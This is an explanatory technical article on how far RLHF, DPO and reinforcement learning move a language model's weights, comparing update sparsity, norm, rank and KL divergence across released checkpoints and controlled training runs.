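# How far RLHF and KL-regularized training move a language model's weights, and whether small updates explain smooth interpolation

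## What it means for a tuned model to stay close to its starting point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers arranged mostly in large matrices. RLHF often changes the model's behaviour a great deal while leaving the weights very close to their starting values. Engineers make use of this by mixing the tuned weights with the starting weights in some proportion. The mixture usually works, and its behaviour falls somewhere between that of the two models. Whether the closeness of the weights explains why the mixture works is a harder question, and the answer depends on how distance is measured and which model it is measured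 from.

### Which model is the starting point

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate answers that someone wrote or selected. RLHF usually comes third. People compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

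Two other methods can replace RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so RLHF usually starts from the SFT model, not the pretrained one. One exception is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by running reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model.

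The word "base" can refer to either a pretrained model or an SFT model. Most people use it for the pretrained model, but Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" for the SFT model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also call an SFT checkpoint the base model when they measure how reinforcement learning changed it. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list both purely pretrained models and models that had already gone through SFT in the "base model" column of a table.

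The choice of starting point matters because the training stages move the weights by very different amounts. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared successive checkpoints of several open models, chiefly the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3. SFT moved the weights by about 15% of their overall size, while the DPO and reinforcement learning stages moved them by between 0.01% and 0.15%. The difference between a finished chat model's weights and the pretrained weights therefore comes almost entirely from SFT. Below, the starting model is always the model from which the training run in question begins. Its weights are θ_0, the tuned weights are θ_1, and the update is the difference Δ = θ_1 − θ_0, which some authors call the task vector.

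### What the KL penalty acts on

A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones in its training data. Without some restraint, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a language model in pursuit of reward can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well because the reward model misjudges them. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, and in RLHF the reference is normally the starting model itself. Training then tries to maximize

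E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a whole answer and r(x, y) is the reward. The policy π_θ gives the probabilities that the model with weights θ assigns to answers, and π_ref gives the reference model's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues note that, in practice, the standard method subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward of each sampled answer.

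This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that expression into the objective in place of r, and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term reaches its best value, zero, only when the policy equals π_opt. So the ideal tuned model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that revises it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of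 statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and adds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives a dull answer a probability of 90% and a better one 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the weight of the better answer by e², about 7.4, which gives it a probability of 45% after normalization. The KL divergence from the reference is then 0.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, the better answer's probability exceeds 99.9%, and the divergence is 2.3 nats. A model trained with a KL penalty can still change its behaviour almost completely if β is small relative to the differences in reward.

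Real training only approximates this optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, approaches it by repeatedly sampling and taking small steps. DPO uses the formula directly. Solving it for r gives the reward as β times a log-ratio between policy and reference, plus a term in Z(x) that drops out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The DPO loss therefore contains β and the reference model, even though it has no separate penalty term.

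No weight appears anywhere in the objective except through the probabilities that the weights produce. This leaves a good deal of slack. Take a network layer whose units pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones. Double every weight leading into the layer and halve every weight leading out, and the network computes exactly what it did before. The KL divergence is zero and the weights have moved a long way. In the other direction, a small move can have a large effect if it happens to lie along a sensitive direction. For a small enough update, Shiromani writes, the KL divergence is approximately

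KL ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher matrix, records how strongly the output probabilities respond to each combination of weight changes. He then compared real updates with random ones of the same size. Long stretches of pretraining moved the outputs about as much as a random change would. The DPO updates in released 7- and 8-billion-parameter models moved them between 378 and 22,570 times as much, measured in KL. A limit on KL is therefore a tight limit on weight change in some directions and hardly any limit in others.

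### Four measures of closeness

The simplest measure is update sparsity, the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues write it as 1 − ‖θ_1 − θ_0‖₀ / n, where n is the number of weights and ‖·‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries. Sparsity here describes the update, so a model with no zero weights can receive a very sparse update and still have no zero weights afterwards.

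A count of changed weights doesn't measure how far each one moved. To measure the size of the update, researchers use its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing this by the norm of the starting weights gives the update's relative size, which is about 0.15 for Shiromani's SFT stages.

Rank describes the pattern of the update within a single weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of terms, each a column multiplied by a row, with a strength called a singular value. The exact rank is the number of non-zero singular values. A rank-one update pushes the matrix's output in a single direction, however many entries it changes. Effective rank is the number of singular values that account for most of the update's size, given a chosen cut-off such as 99% of the sum of squares.

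Of these measures, only the KL divergence of the outputs measures the model's behavior. Its value depends on the choice of prompts and on the order of the two models. The penalty in RLHF averages over answers from the tuned model, whereas Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, average over answers from the starting model to study forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. They found that this KL divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models, while the size of the weight change and the sparsity of the update were not consistent predictors. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relation in language models, a correlation of 0.52 with KL estimated from 100 examples, which would correspond to about a quarter of the variation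 on a straight-line fit. A small output divergence is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a model has kept its old abilities.

Sparsity and low rank are different properties of an update, though people easily confuse them because both suggest that little changed. Suppose one update to a 4×4 matrix adds 0.02 to each of the four diagonal entries. It is sparse, but it has full rank. An update that adds 0.01 to all sixteen entries has rank 1, even though it changes every entry.

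| Update | Entries changed | Frobenius norm | Singular values | Exact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on the diagonal | 4 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.01 everywhere | 16 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.04, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The two are equally large. The diagonal update is sparse and has the highest rank a 4×4 matrix can have, while the uniform update is dense and has the lowest rank short of zero. Neither property implies the other. (They can also coincide: change one entry only, and the update is sparse and has rank one.)

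The two updates also change the matrix's output differently, depending on the input. For the input (1, −1, 0, 0), the uniform update adds nothing because its equal entries cancel, while the diagonal update adds (0.02, −0.02, 0, 0). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the uniform update adds twice as much as the diagonal one.

Exact rank is also sensitive to tiny changes. Adding 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of the uniform update makes its singular values 0.0401 and three of 0.0001. The exact rank rises from one to four, but the effective rank is still one because one direction carries practically the whole change. Mukherjee and colleagues report updates from reinforcement learning that left at least 68.5% of weights unchanged and yet had, in the models they checked, over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Those figures rule out an update of low exact rank, but they don't show how many directions carry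 most of the change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to save memory, has the opposite combination. It freezes the original weights and trains an update that is low-rank by construction but generally alters nearly every entry of the matrix.

### Rounding, and the straight line between two models

The count of unchanged weights depends on how the computer stores them. Most language models use bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit format with 7 stored fraction bits, in which the gap between neighbouring values is wider for larger numbers. The values next to a weight w lie between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, according to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding cancels any change smaller than about 0.00006. A typical step in reinforcement learning is far smaller,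 around 0.000003 at the learning rate that Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) use in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. About twenty such steps in the same direction must add up before the stored value changes, and they can add up only if the trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001, but Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable in bf16 because the spacing is uneven. Near 0.0001, for example, a weight can move by about twenty representable values and still count as unchanged.

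Interpolation means taking part of the update. The interpolated weights are

θ_η = θ_0 + ηΔ

where η = 0 gives the starting model, η = 1 the tuned model, and η = 0.5 the point halfway between them. Values above 1 extrapolate past the tuned model. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use this step to pull tuned models back toward their initialization. Three of the four measures behave simply along the line. The Frobenius norm is proportional to η, while the exact rank and the share of changed weights stay constant for every η above zero, apart from rounding. KL is less predictable. Close to the starting model it grows roughly as η², so half the update costs about a quarter of the divergence, but this approximation comes with no guarantee further out.

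The formula also doesn't guarantee that the models in between work. Averaging two models' weights is different from averaging their answers, because a network multiplies its weights together. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might return a·b·x for an input x. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return x, so they are identical by any measure of output, but their midpoint, (0, 0), always returns zero. If the second setting were (1.01, 0.99), the midpoint would return almost exactly x. Fine-tuned language models may resemble this second case. Researchers have often found that models tuned from the same start lie on a straight line of well-performing weights, which they call linear mode connectivity. But language models have billions of weights rather than two, so the resemblance needs evidence.

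### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that the updates are small, that the KL penalty makes them small, and that their small size or low rank is why interpolated models behave smoothly. Any of them could be false while the others are true.

Comparing the weights before and after training is enough to show that updates are small, as long as we specify the measure and the starting model. The measure matters because an update can have a tiny norm and still be full rank.

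The KL penalty is a proposed cause, and testing it takes training runs that differ only in the penalty. Ramé and colleagues write that KL regularization "forces the policy to remain close to its initialization". When β is large enough, the objective does keep the model's outputs close, but showing that the weights also stay close takes a further argument, for the reasons given above. There is already some reason to doubt that the penalty is the cause, because many reinforcement learning runs don't use one. Miahi and Belilovsky leave it out, and so do Shenfeld and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues' models still moved less in KL under reinforcement learning than under SFT, so something other than an explicit KL term kept them close.

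The claim about interpolation is the hardest to test. Small updates and smooth interpolation occur in the same models, but both might have another cause. Ramé and colleagues think shared pretraining keeps the tuned models within one region of weights. Showing that the size or rank of the update explains smooth interpolation would require varying it, holding the rest of the training fixed as far as possible, and checking whether the path between the two models changes.

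## Comparing released models before and after tuning

Developers of open models often publish the weights from several stages of training, so researchers can calculate each update by subtracting one set from the next, without repeating the training. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for public models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted the weights that reinforcement learning had left unchanged.

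They use "reinforcement learning" broadly. Their list includes PPO, its relative GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, and PRIME, which also rewards the intermediate steps of a solution. It also includes DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of preference data. The models that sampled fresh answers during training are all for mathematics and reasoning. No row therefore represents classic RLHF, which uses PPO and a reward model learned from human preferences. DPO and its relatives come closest.

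### How many weights change

The main counts use the tolerance of 0.00001, and an appendix repeats most of them with a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

| Method | Starting model | Tuned model | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁵) | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu-3 8B SFT | Tülu-3 8B DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tülu-3 70B SFT | Tülu-3 70B DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B Instruct | DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 68.5% | 68.1% |
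| GRPO | DeepSeek-V3 base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | – |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | Mistral-ORPO-beta | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | Mistral-ORPO-alpha | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B SFT | Eurus 7B KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| KTO | Llama-3 8B SFT | Llama-3 8B KTO | 81.2% | – |
| PPO | Mistral 7B SFT | Math-Shepherd 7B RL | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| SimPO | Llama-3 8B SFT | Llama-3 8B SimPO | 86.5% | 79.5% |
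| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B SFT | Eurus-2 7B PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| SFT | Three pretrained models | Tülu-3 8B and 70B SFT, Eurus-2 7B SFT | 6–15% | – |

Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for more than 8,000 steps, directly from a pretrained model, still left 86.0% of its weights unchanged.

Mistral-ORPO-alpha, which appears only in the appendix, falls well below the stated minimum of that range, with 53.2% of its weights unchanged. The main list also gives 86.5% for a SimPO model that the appendix puts at 76.4%. The higher figure belongs to a sibling model, as the table above shows. Zephyr-7B-beta, a released DPO model, does not fit the pattern, with only about 7% of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to preference data that differed from what the model itself would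 generate.

The choice of tolerance matters a great deal for some models, because the stored value of a weight below about 0.002 can change by less than the tolerance and be counted as unchanged. For larger weights, any change in the stored value exceeds the tolerance. A fixed tolerance can therefore overstate the sparsity of a bf16 update but cannot understate it.

The stricter column shows how much the first test overstates the share of unchanged weights. The Eurus KTO model drops from 96.0% to 71.8% and Math-Shepherd from 80.8% to 52.5%, so more than a quarter of Math-Shepherd's weights had moved by amounts too small for the first test to detect. DeepSeekMath's figure barely drops. Shiromani's separate analysis of the Tülu-3 8B DPO update found that 76% of its entries were zero, which matches the stricter count. Among the models with both figures, about 50% to 88% of weights are unchanged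 under the smaller tolerance.

Two later papers use the same tolerance. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports that reinforcement learning changes 5% to 30% of weights. But he covers many of the same checkpoints and gives the same breakdown of the PRIME model's weights, so his paper is not an independent replication. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examines open RLVR models and again finds that RLVR changes fewer weights than SFT, whichever algorithm the developers used.

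Zhu and colleagues tested a newer set of models, using a relative tolerance instead of a fixed one. They count a weight as unchanged if its values before and after tuning differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than that, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored values are identical.

| Starting model | Tuned model | Method | Training data | Unchanged |
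|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | Mixed | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | Code | 45.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code-1.5B | GRPO | Code | 52.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | GRPO | Mixed | 38.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | Reinforce++ | Mixed | 36.3% |
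| Qwen3-8B base | Klear-Reasoner-8B SFT | SFT | Mathematics, code | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | Mathematics, code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B base | GT-Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B base | Zhu and colleagues' own run | DAPO | Mathematics | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B base | UniReason-14B SFT | SFT | Mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B base | UniReason-14B RL | GRPO | Mathematics | 68.3% |
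| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO | Mathematics | 79.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | DAPO | Mathematics | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | Mathematics | 91.7% |

Under the better test, reinforcement learning leaves 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT leaves 0.6% to 18.8%, so the gap between them remains. The pair tuned from Qwen3-14B gives the fairest comparison, because the two models share a starting point and perform about equally well on mathematics. In that pair, SFT changed 81% of the weights and reinforcement learning changed 32%.

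The five lowest RL figures all belong to models that began as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Of these, the two ProRL models have the lowest figures and the longest training, which took more than 3,000 steps in the original ProRL run. In a longer run, small steps in the same direction have more time to add up to a visible change. *Sparsity Curse* found that the share of unchanged weights declined gradually during PPO training in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues also saw a gradual decline across 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run, although the share seemed to level off near 80%. The number of steps is not the only influence, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for longer than ProRL but far fewer of its weights changed.

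### Where the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues examined a DPO model and a PRIME model and found that the changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix of every layer. The exception was layer normalization, a small set of parameters that rescale the signals passing between layers, which hardly changed. Rounding may account for much of this. Developers usually initialize these parameters at 1, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are between 0.004 and 0.008 apart, and a reinforcement learning run typically moves a weight by much less than that.

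Separate runs tend to change the same weights more often than chance predicts. Mukherjee and colleagues trained two DPO models from Tülu-3 8B SFT with different random seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, so by chance, 36.7% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual figure was 60.5%. They also compared runs with different training data, and then compared a DPO run of their own with the released PRIME model, which differed in seed, data and algorithm.

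| What differed | Share of run 1's changes also in run 2 | By chance | Share of run 2's changes also in run 1 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Zhu and colleagues compared the five RL models descended from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose developers had used different data and algorithms. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in either. In the network's 13th block, the index averaged about 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. The two runs with different seeds scored about 0.43, against 0.22 expected by chance. The agreement among the five models is therefore weaker relative to chance. Their index is higher because their updates are denser, and denser updates overlap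 more even by chance.

Zhu and colleagues mapped the overlap by counting how many of the five runs had changed each weight, and found stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices in the attention layers and along columns of the attention output matrix. Attention layers consist of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens differently, and the density of changes varied both between heads and within them. In a run that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves, the peaks and troughs in density persisted from step 240 to step 1,200 while the total number of changes grew. Models from the Llama and Mistral families had similar stripes.

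Zhu and colleagues also tested whether RL updates tend to change principal weights, which are the weights with the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of their matrix. This approximation keeps only the terms with the largest singular values. Earlier work had found that disturbing principal weights badly damages a model's reasoning. RL updates changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and changed weights of small magnitude more often. They infer that the structure of the pretrained network steers reinforcement learning away from its most sensitive weights.

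Part of this pattern would appear even without such steering. The maps record changes in stored values, and a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Principal weights tend to be large, so their stored values would change less often. Runs from the same starting model also share the same small weights, whose stored values change most easily, so we should expect some overlap above chance even if every run updated all weights equally.

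To test their explanation, Zhu and colleagues scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the network's output. They then trained the scrambled model and compared the locations of its weight changes with those from a normal run. The overlap fell to chance in the scrambled layers but stayed high elsewhere. In one of the two layers they had shuffled the attention heads, which would reduce a position-by-position overlap even if training changed the same heads. The other layer is a better test because they only rotated its value and output matrices. The result suggests that the location of the changes depends on how the starting weights encode the network's function. However, rotation also changes the size of individual weights, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a weight's sensitivity from that of its size.

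### Singular values and principal subspaces

Weight matrices can also be compared as a whole before and after training. Each singular value of a matrix belongs to one input direction and one output direction, and the directions with the largest singular values span the principal subspaces. Zhu and colleagues measured how far these subspaces rotate during training, and how much the list of singular values changes as a fraction of its original size. They did this for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that went through SFT and then RL, for the long ProRL run, and for the two 14-billion-parameter models matched on mathematics. RL rotated the subspaces only a little and barely changed the singular values, while SFT changed both much more.

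The same held for RL-trained agents that search the web or write software. It also held for two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers had tuned for instruction following, one with DPO and the other with SimPO. These two models are closer to RLHF and extend the finding from verifiable rewards to preference data, though only for a single starting model.

Some of this stability follows from the small size of the updates. The relative shift in a matrix's singular values can never exceed the relative size of its update:

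‖σ(W_1) − σ(W_0)‖ / ‖σ(W_0)‖ ≤ ‖W_1 − W_0‖ / ‖W_0‖

Here W_0 and W_1 are the matrix before and after training, σ(W) is its list of singular values, and matrix norms are Frobenius norms. If an update is 0.1% of a matrix, the singular values can't shift by more than 0.1%. The bound on rotation is weaker, because it divides the size of the update by the gap between the singular values inside the subspace and those outside it. When that gap is narrow, a small update may rotate the subspace far. The small rotations therefore provide information about direction that the norm alone does not.

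Even SFT changes the overall profile of singular values very little. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 chains of released models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the singular values before and after a training stage exceeded 0.9999 every time, for SFT as well as reinforcement learning. This measure is less sensitive than Zhu and colleagues' because it ignores uniform scaling, and a cosine of 0.9999 still allows a difference of about 1.4% beyond any such scaling. SFT could therefore still cause many times the drift of reinforcement learning. But Zhu and colleagues' description of SFT as something that "distorts the spectrum" sounds more drastic than the changes in most of these models.

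Qi and colleagues also tested whether the changes in singular values matter for performance. They wrote each update in terms of the starting matrix's own singular directions and removed the part that only strengthens or weakens existing pairs of input and output directions. The rest of the update either connects existing directions in new ways or uses directions that the original matrix did not use. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had raised a model's average on five mathematics benchmarks by at least one point, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its fully tuned version after the removal. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. It often got stuck in loops of second-guessing and used the word "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

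In the same chains, the reconnections introduced by reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular to those from the preceding SFT stage. Unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the angle alone doesn't show that the two stages do different jobs. Qi and colleagues found no clear geometric difference that would let them tell which algorithm had produced an update.

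### How far the weights travel

Published figures for the relative size of updates are scarce, and Shiromani provides the most useful set.

| Training stage | Model | Relative size of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | Olmo-3 7B | 37–38% |
| SFT | Olmo-3 7B | 15–16% |
| RL directly from the pretrained model, five runs | Olmo-3 7B | 0.064–0.15% |
| DPO | OLMo-2 1B | 0.085% |
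| RLVR after DPO | OLMo-2 1B | 0.053% |

The SFT updates for Olmo-3 were at least 100 times larger than the updates from five reinforcement learning runs that began at the pretrained model. No SFT stage came before those runs, so SFT can't have made their updates small by making most of the needed changes first.

Tuning changed many of the OLMo-2 DPO model's weights, but only slightly. About 52% of its stored weights changed, and the norm of the whole update is 0.085% of the norm of the weights. Among the weights that changed, the root-mean-square change was about 0.12% of a typical weight's size.

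Zephyr-7B may be a more extreme case. Shiromani reports that the weights moved by 0.01% to 0.1% in released DPO stages, including Zephyr's, while Mukherjee and colleagues found that over 90% of Zephyr's weights had changed. If both measured from the same SFT checkpoint, nearly every weight moved but the total distance was tiny. But Mukherjee and colleagues do not name their starting checkpoint, and if it was an earlier one, their count also includes weights changed during SFT.

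*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) ranks the methods in a similar order, using absolute norms. The average update norm was 21.24 for distillation from another model's stored answers, 10.75 for SFT, 1.46 for distillation on the model's own answers, 0.79 for DPO and 0.01 for DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. These can't be converted to percentages without the norms of the starting weights, and the methods did not all train on the same data. Even so, the SFT update was about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update, which was the smallest despite having no penalty for leaving the starting model. Neither source gives a relative norm for PPO with a reward model learned from human preferences, the classic form of RLHF, so its distance has to be guessed from the results for these other methods.

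Like the DPO updates, the small updates from reinforcement learning have a disproportionately large effect on outputs. Shiromani compared each update with random weight changes of the same size. Measured in KL, the RL and RLVR updates changed the output probabilities 388 to 1,508 times as much as the random changes did, while the SFT updates changed them 5 to 6 times as much.

### Which tokens change

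In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly compared the outputs of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two models trained from it by RLVR, one using DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO under tighter restraints. Each tuned model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At each token of those answers, Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities that the tuned model and Qwen2.5-32B assigned to the next token, given the same preceding text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each model's distribution from the midpoint between the two. It is zero for identical distributions and at most log 2, about 0.69.

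The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It was highest near the start of an answer, where the approach is set, and rose again slightly at the end. Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the tuned model's most probable token was among the starting model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top tokens had a probability below 1% in the starting model.

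These percentages partly reflect how predictable text is. Many tokens complete a word or copy a number from the line above, and almost any two competent models will agree on them. The percentages also depend on the method, because Meng and colleagues kept only the likeliest tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the truncated distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. But when the researchers repeated the measurement without truncation on the following year's problems, most positions still showed almost no change.

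A comparison with SFT helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the predictability of text. Meng and colleagues used SFT to train the same 32-billion-parameter model for five passes over 42,000 answers distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The SFT model diverged from the starting model at more positions than the DAPO model did, and more often preferred tokens that the starting model had ranked low. Predictable text alone would not produce that difference. But the SFT model learned from another model's writing, while the DAPO model learned from its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

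The few positions that change account for most of the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues generated answers with the starting model but took the next token from the tuned model wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold, up to a limited number of times. They also did the reverse, inserting the starting model's tokens into the tuned model's answers. The token counts below exclude cases where both models chose the same token.

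| Model that writes the answer | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens replaced per answer | AIME 2024 accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Starting model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Starting model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Starting model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A tuned model can match its predecessor at nearly every token and still solve five times as many problems. Each token affects the ones after it, so a few early differences can lead to a different solution, an effect that an average over tokens doesn't show.

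The number of tokens that change after tuning doesn't directly show how many weights changed. The network uses the same weights at every position, so changing a single weight can affect every token in an answer. An update to all the weights can also leave most tokens unchanged if the model already gave them probabilities close to 1.

### Differences in data, learning rate and duration

Released models show what typical training runs do, but they are much less useful for finding out why, because the runs differ in several ways at once.

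Learning rate is the clearest example. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) collected the learning rates used to train the checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The SFT runs for Tülu-3 used 0.000005 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.000002 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The median for the nine RL and preference-trained models with published rates was 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate for the smaller SFT model. The Eurus KTO model, which had the highest share of unchanged weights at the original tolerance, used this median rate. Miahi and Belilovsky regard learning rate as the main control on how many bf16 weights visibly change, so differences in learning rate could explain part of a gap between SFT and RL like the one in the tables.

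In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above roughly 0.000005, so developers can't always use a learning rate that suits SFT for reinforcement learning. Because a low learning rate is part of how people do reinforcement learning in practice, the comparison fairly describes the two kinds of training. It doesn't show whether the reward, the data or the step size keeps the update small.

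The amount of training data also varies. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found a much smaller update norm for DPO than for SFT in a set of LoRA runs, but the DPO run used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth of the training examples. The paper warns against attributing the smaller norm to DPO itself. The effect of model size is hard to isolate for the same reason. Mukherjee and colleagues observe that larger models in a family tend to have sparser updates, as with the two Tülu-3 DPO models, but developers often choose different learning rates for different sizes, as in the Tülu-3 SFT runs.

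Repeating the full recipe gives nearly the same update size and share of unchanged weights. Shiromani reran the released OLMo-2 DPO stage twice from its published starting point, with the training data in a different order each time. The updates were 0.0859% and 0.0855% of the weights' size, compared with 0.0852% for the released model. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 47.9% for the released model. Finding out which part of the recipe matters requires changing one part while keeping the others fixed.

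## Training runs that change one condition at a time

Researchers have trained pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect, such as the KL penalty, the source of the training answers or the arrangement of the starting weights. Most of these experiments measure either how many weights changed or how much the outputs changed, but not both. A factor that explains one may not explain the other.

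### Removing the KL penalty

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, once with a KL penalty and once without. The run with the penalty left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, and the run without it left 68.8% unchanged. Two of their DPO runs that differed only in random seed matched to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the one-point difference might be real, but it is much smaller than the gap of 50 points or more between most released RL and SFT models.

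The experiment also covered gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that clipping has little effect on sparsity, although they give no separate figure for it. This is plausible because Adam, the optimizer most developers use, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor therefore barely changes the steps, and clipping mainly limits occasional spikes.

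SimPO provides weaker evidence against the penalty as the explanation for unchanged weights. It has no reference model, yet the four released SimPO models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked left 76% to 91% of their weights unchanged at the usual tolerance, and 59% to 79% at the stricter one. But SimPO differs from DPO in other ways too, and nobody compared these models with matched runs that used a penalty.

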